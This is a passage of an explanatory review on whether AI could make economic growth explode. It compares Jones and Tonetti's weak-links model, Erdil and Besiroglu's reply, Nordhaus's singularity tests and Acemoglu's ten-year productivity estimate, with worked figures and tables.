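Growth speeds up if machines take over the remaining tasks faster. It would double if they took over 4 percent of those tasks a year instead of 2. If machines take over the last task, output no longer depends on the number of workers. The acceleration that Davidson describes then becomes possible, especially if machines also produce the ideas. In this model, AI could be one more step in a long process or the end of it, depending on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that earlier machines could not do.

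### The same arithmetic in research

AI could also be very good at parts of research without making research as a whole much faster. Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates the speedup in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Researchers' pay accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, materials and buildings account for the rest. He assumes that laboratories put whatever they save on automated tasks into the remaining ones. The table uses his formula with an elasticity of 1/2.

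| What machines do infinitely well | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Half of what equipment and other non-human inputs do now | 1.4 times |
| All of what those inputs do now | 2.3 times |
| That, plus a quarter of what human researchers do | 4 times |
| That, plus half of what human researchers do | 9 times |
| That, plus 90 percent of what human researchers do | 225 times |

For research to speed up tenfold, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks, however intelligent they are. Beyond that point, having machines take over more tasks helps more than improving them at the tasks they already do. A tenfold speedup requires machines about a hundred times as productive as today's if 60 percent of human tasks are automated, but only about ten times as productive if 80 percent are.

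Jones's main evidence for an elasticity near 1/2 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared research teams in hundreds of fields to see how members' individual contributions combine, and the middle estimate was about 1/2. Machines might combine with people differently. But Jones points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, and economists do not understand the economy a million times better as a result.

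More spending cannot remove every bottleneck. If an AI system needed a bigger particle accelerator to choose between two theories, it would have to wait years for someone to build one. A new drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people. Jones therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics and software design, where thinking is most of the work, much more than drug development or particle physics.

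Even AI research takes more than thinking, because researchers test their ideas by training models on chips. Suppose thinking and experiments each make up half of the cost, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/2 between them. Infinitely fast thinking would make research four times as fast if the company could spend the savings on more chips, but only twice as fast if it could not get any more. In Jones's growth equation, research effort S would then be much smaller than one would expect from the number of AI researchers. That weakens the software feedback loop, though better software could make each experiment cheaper.

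These are also only the initial gains. Some of the speedup fades if ideas get harder to find.

### The weak-links forecasts

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, Jones and Tonetti measure past automation in the United States and project it forward. A weak link is a task that limits output because nothing else can replace it. Their March 2026 draft sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

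No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used an OpenAI chatbot, Deep Research, to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

Automating a task adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because firms do it when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

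These results depend heavily on the chatbot's estimates. Halving the estimated pace of automation would shrink the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report this and plan to repeat the exercise many times.

For the future, they add the feedback loop between output and research, with ideas getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and his co-authors estimated. They then consider two cases:

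- AI continues past trends in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.
- Machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and nearly reaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

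Chad Jones (2026) presented a newer version in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In its fast case, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. In the slow case of the March version, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year if the last human tasks keep shrinking toward zero but never disappear, though it takes more than a century to get close.

Jones and Tonetti call the fast and slow cases two extremes, with the likely outcome somewhere between. The fast case starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. The slow case assumes that AI will be about as good at taking over new tasks as tractors, typewriters and personal computers were.

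Their model also shows that the next few decades of data might reveal little about long-run growth. In the slow case, they compare a future in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks with one in which machines eventually do everything. Growth eventually falls to a low rate in the first and explodes in the second, but the two paths look the same for the first 75 years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by a critic who heard Jones speak, accepts much of the model but disputes its inputs. The data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. The blogger expects robots that can do general-purpose work as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Once robots can do the remaining human tasks, it no longer matters how poorly other tasks substitute for them. That is correct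 as a point about the model, but the robot forecast is much more speculative, and nearly all of the post's argument depends on it.

Jones does not think slow growth would make AI safe. In the May talk, he argued that weak links delay AI's benefits but not its harms, because many things have to go right for an economy to grow, while breaking one essential part can do great damage. He thought it would be easy to justify spending about $100 billion a year on AI safety in the United States, a third of a percent of the country's output.

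### How large a burst could partial automation bring?

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that partial automation could still bring years of explosive growth. Economists distinguish a lasting change in the growth rate from a one-time rise in the level of output, but a large enough one-time rise can take many years. If machines took over 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity were 1/2, output would eventually rise a hundredfold. The economy could grow by 30 percent a year for more than 17 years before reaching that level.

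Even with less favorable numbers, the gain is large. If people had to do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were only 1/3, output would rise eightfold. That would be enough for eight years of growth at 30 percent, but spread over 40 years it would come to little more than 5 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu say that such numbers could plausibly block explosive growth when they discuss AI systems that need human supervision, but when they discuss customers who prefer to deal with people, they say the same numbers could produce it. Both statements can be true, depending on how quickly the change happens.

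Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a rough check of the reply. Between 1950 and 2023, the human share of tasks fell from 67 to 19 percent. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula in which freed workers move to other tasks predicts that output per worker would have risen about sixfold, and it actually rose about fivefold. At an elasticity of 0.7, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider realistic for consumers' choices between goods, the predicted rise is nearly 70-fold. The formula overstates the gain because it treats machines as infinitely productive, and the task shares are uncertain, but the record fits a low elasticity much better than a high one.

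It also supports part of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Partial automation brought a large rise in output, but the rise took 73 years. Over that time, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. For growth to reach 30 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, they would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical rate. Even at an elasticity of 0.7, they would have to take over about 8 percent each year.

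Erdil and Besiroglu find the objection that automation will be slow more compelling than most, especially for physical work, but they still think it is unlikely to be right. By the highest estimate they consider plausible, training AI capable of full automation would take ten billion times as much computing power as training the first AI systems that noticeably affect the economy. Given how quickly chips and software improve, they doubt that closing even this gap would take more than 30 to 40 years. They also note that automating a constant number of tasks each year makes growth accelerate. Automating one task in a hundred removes 2 percent of the remaining human work when people still do half of all tasks, and 10 percent when they do a tenth.

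This argument assumes that AI can eventually learn the hard tasks with enough computing power, and that enough chips are available. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force. A huge increase in output would need many more chips, along with robots, power stations and factories.

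Erdil and Besiroglu see room for output to grow at least a hundredfold before energy or land runs short, even if people use both no more efficiently than now. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. How fast people and machines can build is less certain. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, with a peak near 15 percent. Explosive growth would require twice that peak, which no large economy has come close to, though Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help to close the gap.

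Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that a preference for human service would matter much. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and many may want a human teacher or therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference applies to 5 to 10 percent of tasks, which would still leave room for a very large rise in output. They have little evidence for that guess, and people might well spend a larger share of their income on human company as everything else becomes cheap. Political resistance could also keep people in jobs that machines can do.

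Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all of the work people do. They show in their reply that a few tasks that resist automation do not by themselves rule it out. Their elasticity figures look too optimistic, but a lower elasticity matters less than it first appears, and less than the speed of automation. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output about 27-fold if the freed workers could move to the remaining tasks.

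### Which tasks AI does now and which lag behind

AI has advanced most quickly in software. METR, which tests AI systems, measures, in hours of skilled human work, the length of tasks they complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on tasks with answers a computer can check. But software makes up only about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 1/2, and by less at 0.3. A larger effect would have to come through research or better robots.

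In science, progress varies from one stage of research to the next. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find AI more useful in biology, which has plenty of data, than in parts of physics where researchers have few anomalies to learn from. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps biologists a lot with design. Tools that help scientists decide which questions to ask have had subtler effects. Agrawal and his coauthors think human judgment remains indispensable where data are scarce, which is also where Benjamin Jones's bottlenecks would be tightest.

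Radiology shows how a job can survive the automation of its best-known task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Chad Jones explains that radiologists do much besides reading scans, and that when a machine does one task well, their other tasks become more valuable. He expects the opposite for taxi drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job. Even so, the technology has taken more than 20 years to develop since driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005.

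Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep doing some jobs, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs matter for growth, arguing that robots' software already learns well and mostly needs more data and computing power. Progress on software tasks is weak evidence for either view. Robots that can work in unfamiliar homes and building sites more cheaply than people would be better evidence.

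However, better evidence about robots might not settle the wider disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts for forecasts and examined why the forecasts differed. They differed mainly because the experts disagreed about how much highly capable AI would change the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve.

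## Nordhaus's tests of whether growth is about to accelerate

If growth were about to accelerate, economic statistics might already contain signs of it. William Nordhaus looked for such signs in a paper he first circulated in 2015, and he explained his model and data at length in a revised draft (Nordhaus 2017). In the published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), "Singularity" means a point after which information technology makes growth rise rapidly. For practical purposes, he put the threshold at growth of 20 percent a year, the lower end of the range in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. He concluded that the American economy was not near it.

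### Why substitution in production matters most

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. Information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly. Everything else, from workers to energy and raw materials, improves slowly or not at all. Production needs both, since a farm with perfect weather forecasts still needs land and seed. Output grows according to

output growth = a × (improvement in information capital + growth in its quantity) + (1 − a) × growth of everything else

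where a is the share of income that goes to the owners of information capital. As information capital becomes abundant, this share rises or falls depending on the elasticity of substitution σ between the two inputs. The ratio a/(1 − a) grows at a rate of

(1 − 1/σ) × (growth of effective information capital − growth of everything else)

"Effective" capital is quantity times quality. If σ is below 1, the first factor is negative, so a shrinks toward zero and even very rapid progress in computing eventually makes little difference to growth. If σ is 1, a stays the same and growth is steady. If σ is above 1, a rises toward 100 percent and growth accelerates, because the economy increasingly consists of information capital that produces more information capital.

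In that last stage, the quantity of information capital grows at a rate proportional to its quality. If quality improves by 10 percent a year, this growth rate doubles about every seven years. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output does not become infinite at a finite date, unlike in the hyperbolic models.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, 10 percent annual improvement in capital and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too high to fit on his chart. It passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. Workers ended up with a tiny share of income, yet by year 80 their wages were growing by 200 percent a year because the economy was expanding so fast.

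Substitution between the things people buy has a much weaker effect. Suppose people buy only information and handicrafts, and productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. If the two are elastic substitutes, people spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, and growth in total consumption approaches 10 percent. It cannot go higher, because it is a weighted average of 10 percent and zero. But in production, firms can invest the extra output in more information capital, which produces still more output.

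In one of Nordhaus's examples, computers make up 2.0 percent of consumption in 2000, their relative price falls by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After a decade their share is 2.6 percent, close to the actual figure, and consumption growth is only 0.06 percentage points higher. At that pace, computers would take more than 150 years to reach half of all spending.

### What consumers did when prices fell

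To test whether consumers devote a larger share of their spending to goods that become cheaper, Nordhaus used official US data on 89 categories of spending, from food provided on farms to owner-occupied housing. He estimated how the change in a category's share of spending depended on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means that categories lose share when they become cheaper, so demand is inelastic. One minus the coefficient gives a rough estimate of the elasticity of substitution.

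| Period | Coefficient | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| All four subperiods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Over the whole period, a category whose relative price fell by 10 percent lost about 4.5 percent of its share of spending. This is Baumol's cost disease again, and it slows growth. But only 48 of the 89 categories have data for the whole period since 1929, which weakens the evidence. The coefficient for 1990 to 2013 has the opposite sign, though it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

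Nordhaus calculated that shifts in spending had slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He also found no consistent pattern between prices and shares of spending in six categories of information technology. Between 1990 and 2012, Internet services became about 5 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods, while their share of spending grew by about 25 percent a year. Photographic equipment also became cheaper, but its share fell.

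### The tests of production

The table gives the original results of the six tests of production in the 2017 draft. I.T. stands for information technology.

| What would happen before an acceleration | What the American data showed | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | Estimates from about 0.5 to 1.3 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
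| Capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent | Up by as much as 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive, about 2100 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Down by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Up from 4.6 percent in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012 | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| TFP growth rises in industries outside I.T., if statistics understate progress in I.T. | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

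The first test concerns the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, on which the whole model depends, and its results are inconclusive. Earlier studies had put the elasticity anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's estimate was 1.08 if technology had favored neither input since 1948, but 0.66 if it had steadily favored one of them.

He also calculated elasticities for information capital. Most were above 1 from 1929 to 2015, but the figure for computers since 2000 was 0.6. These calculations compare how much of one kind of capital firms own with its price relative to other capital, so they can show firms substituting computers for other equipment, but not for workers.

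The productivity test is the most informative of the six, because accelerating growth, whatever its cause, eventually has to appear in the productivity data. Productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century until the 1950s and then fell. Nordhaus pointed out that a continued rise would not have been conclusive, since it could have had causes unrelated to computers.

Nordhaus got the date of 2100 from capital's share of income, counting everything except workers' pay as capital income. The share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and he calculated when it would reach 80 percent at that rate. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent when the share reached that level. His margin of 20 years either way looks too narrow. Since 1990 the share had risen by only about 0.2 points a year, and at that pace going from 40 to 80 percent would take about 200 years.

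A more serious problem with this test is that in the model only information capital's share rises, while the data also include rent from houses, profits and the income of self-employed people. Some economists attribute much of the measured rise to housing or to errors in the data. Nordhaus himself said that nobody understood the rise well enough to connect it with computers. The test counts as positive, but it is weak evidence that an acceleration has begun, and the 2100 date is a weak forecast.

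The capital-output ratio test is negative overall, but the results differ by type of capital. Total private capital shrank slightly relative to output, while information-processing equipment grew relative to output throughout. That growth slowed from 6.4 percent a year from 1960 to 1990 to 3.9 percent from 2000 to 2012, whereas it should speed up if an acceleration is approaching.

Information capital's share of the capital stock rose mostly because of software, research and other intellectual property. Computers and related equipment fell from 4.5 percent of the stock in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012. If information capital's share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 80 percent around 2150, but if it rises by the same number of percentage points each year, that will take more than 600 years.

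The last test in the table addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if I.T. were improving much faster than the statistics showed, airlines and other industries that use it would show unexplained productivity gains. Only a few did. Even in computers and electronics, productivity growth fell from 11.0 percent a year before 2000 to 4.5 percent afterward.

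That leaves technology sold directly to consumers, which made up about 2.5 percent of the economy. Nordhaus supposed that statisticians underestimated its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound. The draft gives the effect on total productivity growth as 0.025 points a year, but 2.5 percent of the economy times 10 points is 0.25. The corrected figure, a quarter of TFP growth since 2000, weakens Nordhaus's remark that such errors would hardly matter, but it is far too small to hide explosive growth.

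### How many tests, and what they add up to

Summaries give different numbers of tests because Nordhaus revised the list. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson counts six but treats the elasticity of substitution as separate evidence. The 2017 draft also has six, but the elasticity is the first of them. Davidson reports that the published article has seven, of which five point away from explosive growth and two point to it around 2100.

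According to Davidson, the published tests cover real wages and the price of capital as well as productivity, capital's share of income and the amount of capital. Wages appear in the 2017 draft only as supporting data. Wage growth should accelerate as a singularity approaches, but in private business it slowed from 2.6 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.5 percent between 2000 and 2013.

Average wages could mislead, however, if machines replaced only some workers. Nordhaus considered a case in which machines can do everything that unskilled workers do. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of machines while skilled wages rise steeply, so the average might not move much at first. He thought computers could also replace doctors and professors before less skilled workers.

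Davidson adds that Nordhaus ran three of the tests on I.T. alone. One implied that explosive growth was more than a century away, one was positive but gave no date, and one was negative. The I.T. data were slightly more favorable to an acceleration than the whole-economy data, but they did not support one within a few decades.

Nordhaus did not say how probable an acceleration was. Five negative results out of seven don't justify putting the chance of one before 2100 below 10 percent, because the tests overlap. When productivity grows slowly, wages usually do too, so two negative results may reflect one fact. Taken at face value, the two positive results also suggest an acceleration around 2100, which would make one this century more than a remote possibility. The results are good evidence that the kind of acceleration Nordhaus tested for was not under way by 2014, but they give little basis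 for estimating its probability over the rest of the century.

### What the tests leave out

Nordhaus tested one route to explosive growth, in which information capital replaces other inputs in production. The models that AI risk funders paid for rely mainly on another route, in which AI speeds up research and the gains from better technology fund more AI. Hanson noted that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible one.

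Nordhaus mentioned research that builds on its own results, but set it aside because productivity growth had not accelerated and because the early models assumed that research did not suffer from diminishing returns. The second reason does not apply to semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find. The first is weaker than it seems, because those models also predict steady growth as long as people do nearly all the research, as they did in the period Nordhaus examined.

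If AI sped up research across the economy, the productivity test would eventually detect it, though the other tests might not. A feedback loop confined to AI software would be even harder to detect, because software of every kind made up only 1.6 percent of the American capital stock in 2012. Its value could double and still be only about 3 percent of the total.

The tests also work best if the elasticity of substitution stays roughly constant, which Nordhaus illustrated might not happen with the example of airline pilots. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none means output no longer depends on pilots at all. Data from the first change would show an ordinary gain in productivity, and nobody could tell from them whether the last pilot would ever be removed.

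He thought the difference between these two steps set the singularity apart from steam or electricity, which multiplied human work without replacing human intelligence. He also considered Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that people will keep moving into new tasks as machines take over old ones. He thought that view could fail if machines learned to automate tasks faster than people invented them. Nordhaus's skeptical paper therefore contains much of the case for taking an acceleration seriously, and he disagreed with the funders' researchers mostly about whether it had started.

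### Would the indicators move early enough?

In the introduction to the published article, Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative but said the tests could give early warning. In the draft, he expected that warning signals would give people time to think about how to organize a society in which capital earns nearly all the income.

His own formula shows when that would be true. Suppose capital's share of income has to rise from 40 to 80 percent, which means the ratio of capital income to labor income rises sixfold. With an elasticity of 1.25 and effective capital that grows 15 percentage points a year faster than labor, this takes about 60 years. With an elasticity of 2, it takes about 24 years. If the elasticity is 2 and effective capital grows 50 points a year faster than labor, because AI systems are easy to copy and improve quickly, it takes about seven years. Economists would need a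 few of those seven years to be sure they were seeing a trend.

Information capital's contribution to growth also depends on its share of income. Suppose it earns 5 percent of income, improves by 10 percent a year and grows in quantity by 4 percent a year. It then adds 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss among booms and recessions. If it earned 50 percent of income, the same rates would add 7 points. An economy could therefore be on an accelerating path for decades without unusual growth, although information capital's share of income would be rising.

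Davidson accepted that some part of the economy should show signs of explosive growth before gross domestic product (GDP) does. Nordhaus's results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth by 2040 but did not significantly change it for 2050 to 2100. He did not know how long before an explosion the signs would appear, or exactly what they would look like. He expected the economic value of machine learning to move first, then the economy-wide indicators, then GDP.

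At the time, one forecast had the market for deep learning, the main branch of machine learning, growing 42 percent a year from 2017 to 2023. Davidson acknowledged that many small industries grow that fast for a while and never affect the whole economy. He thought machine learning might be different because it could eventually automate a large part of the thinking that people do at work. That is a reason to watch the industry, but its growth rate alone cannot show whether it will transform the economy, as electricity did, or have little effect on it, as 3D television did.

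Davidson also cited work by Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind its best demonstrations while firms reorganize to use it. This lag explains how AI can be impressive while productivity figures remain poor. But it also supports Nordhaus's tests, because if firms need decades to reorganize around AI, growth will probably rise slowly enough for his indicators to show it. The indicators would fail mainly if AI could do most jobs without much reorganization, for example by taking over a worker's tasks through the same software and e-mail the worker used.

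### What has changed since

The data are much older than the article. In Nordhaus's *Data and Code* (2021), the archive that accompanies it, the main spreadsheets on consumption and the capital stock date from June 2014. He last changed the productivity files in 2019. Davidson treated the tests as evidence about the American economy as of 2014 and used 2040 as his cutoff. Almost half of that interval has now passed, so the original results are much less reassuring about the next 14 years than they once were.

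Newer data bear mainly on the productivity test and do not reverse its result. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* examined the growth predictions of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularize the singularity. It found that economic growth had followed its earlier trend with no obvious increase. American GDP grew by more than 3.5 percent in only two of the years examined, 2004 and 2021. The foundation attributes the 2004 growth to the start of the housing bubble and the 2021 growth to the recovery from the pandemic recession.

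GDP growth is a cruder measure than TFP because it also rises when more people work, but the difference hardly matters for detecting growth of 20 percent a year. Kurzweil acknowledged a puzzle in 2024: if technology were causing net job losses, the economy should need fewer hours of work for the same output, and measured productivity should rise markedly.

The decline Jones and Tonetti found in computers' share of business income is also evidence against the kind of acceleration Nordhaus tested for. But their measure leaves out software and research, which accounted for most of the growth in Nordhaus's figures, so it only partly updates his test.

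Some dangers could arrive before these indicators change. Nordhaus worried about autonomous weapons and about an arms race between rival superintelligent systems, which a single unethical designer could start. He checked military spending for signs that machines were replacing people and found none, since pay had risen slightly as a share of American defense output over two decades. But a few effective autonomous weapons could change a war without changing that share much.

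## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity over ten years

While Nordhaus looked for signs of an acceleration in past data, Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to productivity in the near future by adding up its effects task by task. He circulated a draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* in April 2024 and published the final version in the journal *Economic Policy* later that year. Acemoglu (2024) concluded that AI would raise TFP in the United States by a total of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. American TFP grows by that much in about eight months at the rate Nordhaus measured for 2000 to 2014.

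### From tasks to one multiplication

In Acemoglu's model, production consists of many tasks, such as drafting letters or repairing wiring. Firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. He orders the tasks by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest, so machines do every task up to a cutoff and people do the rest. The tasks combine into total output through the same kind of equation that Aghion, Jones and Jones used, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5.

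AI can raise productivity in this model in four ways:

- Machines take over tasks from people, which moves the cutoff.
- People get better at tasks they keep, for example because AI does part of the work.
- Machines get better at tasks they already do, which Acemoglu calls the deepening of automation.
- People get new tasks that did not exist before.

Working out the total gain might seem to require knowing how workers, machines and prices adjust across thousands of tasks. Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, makes this unnecessary if the improvements are small:

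TFP growth = the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's share of GDP × the productivity improvement in that task)

The theorem relies on competition. If an extra hour of work produced more value in one task than in another, employers would already have moved workers there. So moving a few more workers hardly changes total output, and only the direct improvement counts. If a task that makes up 2 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. It makes no difference whether AI replaced the workers or helped them, which suited Acemoglu because his data did not separate the two. He could then simplify the sum to a single multiplication:

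TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

### The inputs

To estimate how much of the economy AI could affect, Acemoglu used a study by Eloundou and co-authors. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, how much of the work in each of 19,265 tasks AI could do. The tasks came from O*NET, a database of American occupations. Acemoglu dropped every task in which AI could do half the work or less, weighted the rest by wages and arrived at about 20 percent.

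Only some of those tasks will be profitable to automate. The only estimate of that share Acemoglu could find came from Svanberg and co-authors, who found that automation would be profitable in 23 percent of the tasks computer vision could do. He applied this figure to every kind of AI, which he acknowledged was "not an innocuous step".

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments, which gave 27 percent. In one, professionals finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. In the other, customer service agents resolved problems 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. He left out an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because the AI tool had been trained heavily on that kind of task. He then multiplied the 27 percent by labor's share of costs, since firms also pay for equipment and buildings.

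| | April 2024 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 20% |
| Exposed tasks in which AI is profitable | 23% | 23% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 27% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 53.5% |
| Saving in total costs | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.71% | 0.66% |

The published figure is lower because Acemoglu revised labor's share of costs. Including the programmers would have raised it to 0.89 percent.

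Acemoglu considered even 0.66 percent too high, because the experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, like boiling an egg or checking the identity of someone locked out of an account. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder to learn because there is no large collection of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI system therefore mostly learns what doctors usually do and performs about as well as an average doctor.

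Acemoglu classified about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy to learn. For the hard tasks, he assumed a 7 percent saving in labor costs, half the saving in customer service. The easy tasks contribute 3.3 percent of GDP times a 14.4 percent saving, and the hard ones 1.3 percent of GDP times 3.7 percent, for a total of 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, but it has little effect on the total, which would still be 0.48 percent with no saving on hard tasks.

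GDP rises by more than TFP because a more productive economy also invests more. If the stock of machines and buildings grows in step with output, GDP rises by 1.16 percent over the decade, or 0.93 percent with the hard tasks included. With an investment boom like those that followed earlier kinds of automation, the gain is 1.4 to 1.56 percent. Acemoglu cautions that the extra investment reduces consumption, so the larger GDP figures overstate the benefit.

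### What Acemoglu left out

These figures cover only two of the four ways in which AI can raise productivity in the model. Acemoglu left out deepening automation because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He also left out new tasks, partly because he thought the industry had little interest in creating them. He did not count AI's effect on science because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

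The estimate therefore does not cover the funders' main question. Acemoglu cites Davidson's 2021 report once, in a footnote about people who think recent AI confirms predictions of a singularity and explosive growth. In his conclusion, he writes that nobody can completely rule out such an outcome, cites Nordhaus on the lack of evidence for it so far, and says his article does not address it.

Some of his other omissions make the estimate too high. Fewer than 1.5 percent of American firms had invested in AI in 2019, and Acemoglu did not expect small firms to catch up quickly. Reorganizing a business around a new technology is also expensive, and one study he cites found that digital technologies might take 20 years to pay off. He concluded that 0.66 percent was probably an upper bound. That may be true for the two effects he counted, but 0.66 percent cannot be an upper bound for AI as a whole,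 because he left out three ways AI could raise productivity further.

### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula and got a gain about ten times as large, 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a comparison published by the Stone Center at MIT, Acemoglu's university, traces the gap to several inputs. Aghion and Bunel's share of tasks exposed to AI is three times Acemoglu's, their share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate is about twice his, and their cost saving is one and a half times his.

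Their 60 percent figure for the share of tasks exposed to AI comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks. Their estimate of a 40 percent saving in labor costs includes the programmers. It also uses the customer service agents' productivity gain after three months, about 25 percent, instead of their 14 percent gain in the first month.

The most important disagreement is over profitability. Acemoglu treats the 23 percent as the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Aghion and Bunel point out that it is the share at current costs, so using it for the whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper in that time. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they did recently, the share reaches about 50 percent within ten years. If costs halve every year, it reaches about 80 percent. Acemoglu did test a decline of 10 percent a year,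 which raised the share to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent.

Because the inputs multiply, raising all of them greatly increases the result. If 60 percent of tasks are exposed, AI is profitable in 80 percent of those and it saves 40 percent of total costs, TFP rises by about 19 percent over the decade. If the 40 percent applies only to labor costs, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the gain is about 11 percent. Even a 19 percent gain is only about 1.8 percent a year, far below explosive growth.

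Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated AI's effect on productivity industry by industry in *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024). They added the benefit to other industries when, for example, legal services become cheaper for the firms that buy them. They also subtracted a loss due to Baumol's cost disease for the case where AI helps only a few industries.

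In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) replaced the share of tasks that are profitable to do with AI with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. They based slow, medium and fast scenarios on the spread of electricity, computers and mobile phones. In these scenarios, 30 to 60 percent of US firms use AI in their core business by 2034.

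They also assumed an average saving of 30 percent and applied it to all costs. This makes sense for AI that helps workers, because a worker who finishes a job sooner also frees up the computer and the office. It is less clearly right for AI that replaces workers. With Acemoglu's own numbers, applying the saving to all costs would nearly double his estimate, to 1.24 percent.

Anthropic used records of what people do with its AI system, Claude, to estimate AI's effect on productivity growth. It arrived at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing estimation methods. This may be too high, because people mostly bring Claude the tasks it does well and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number.

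| Estimate | Share of the economy affected | Saving in total costs | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, published version | 20% × 23% = 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | 60% × 50% = 30% | 23% | 0.68 (TFP) |
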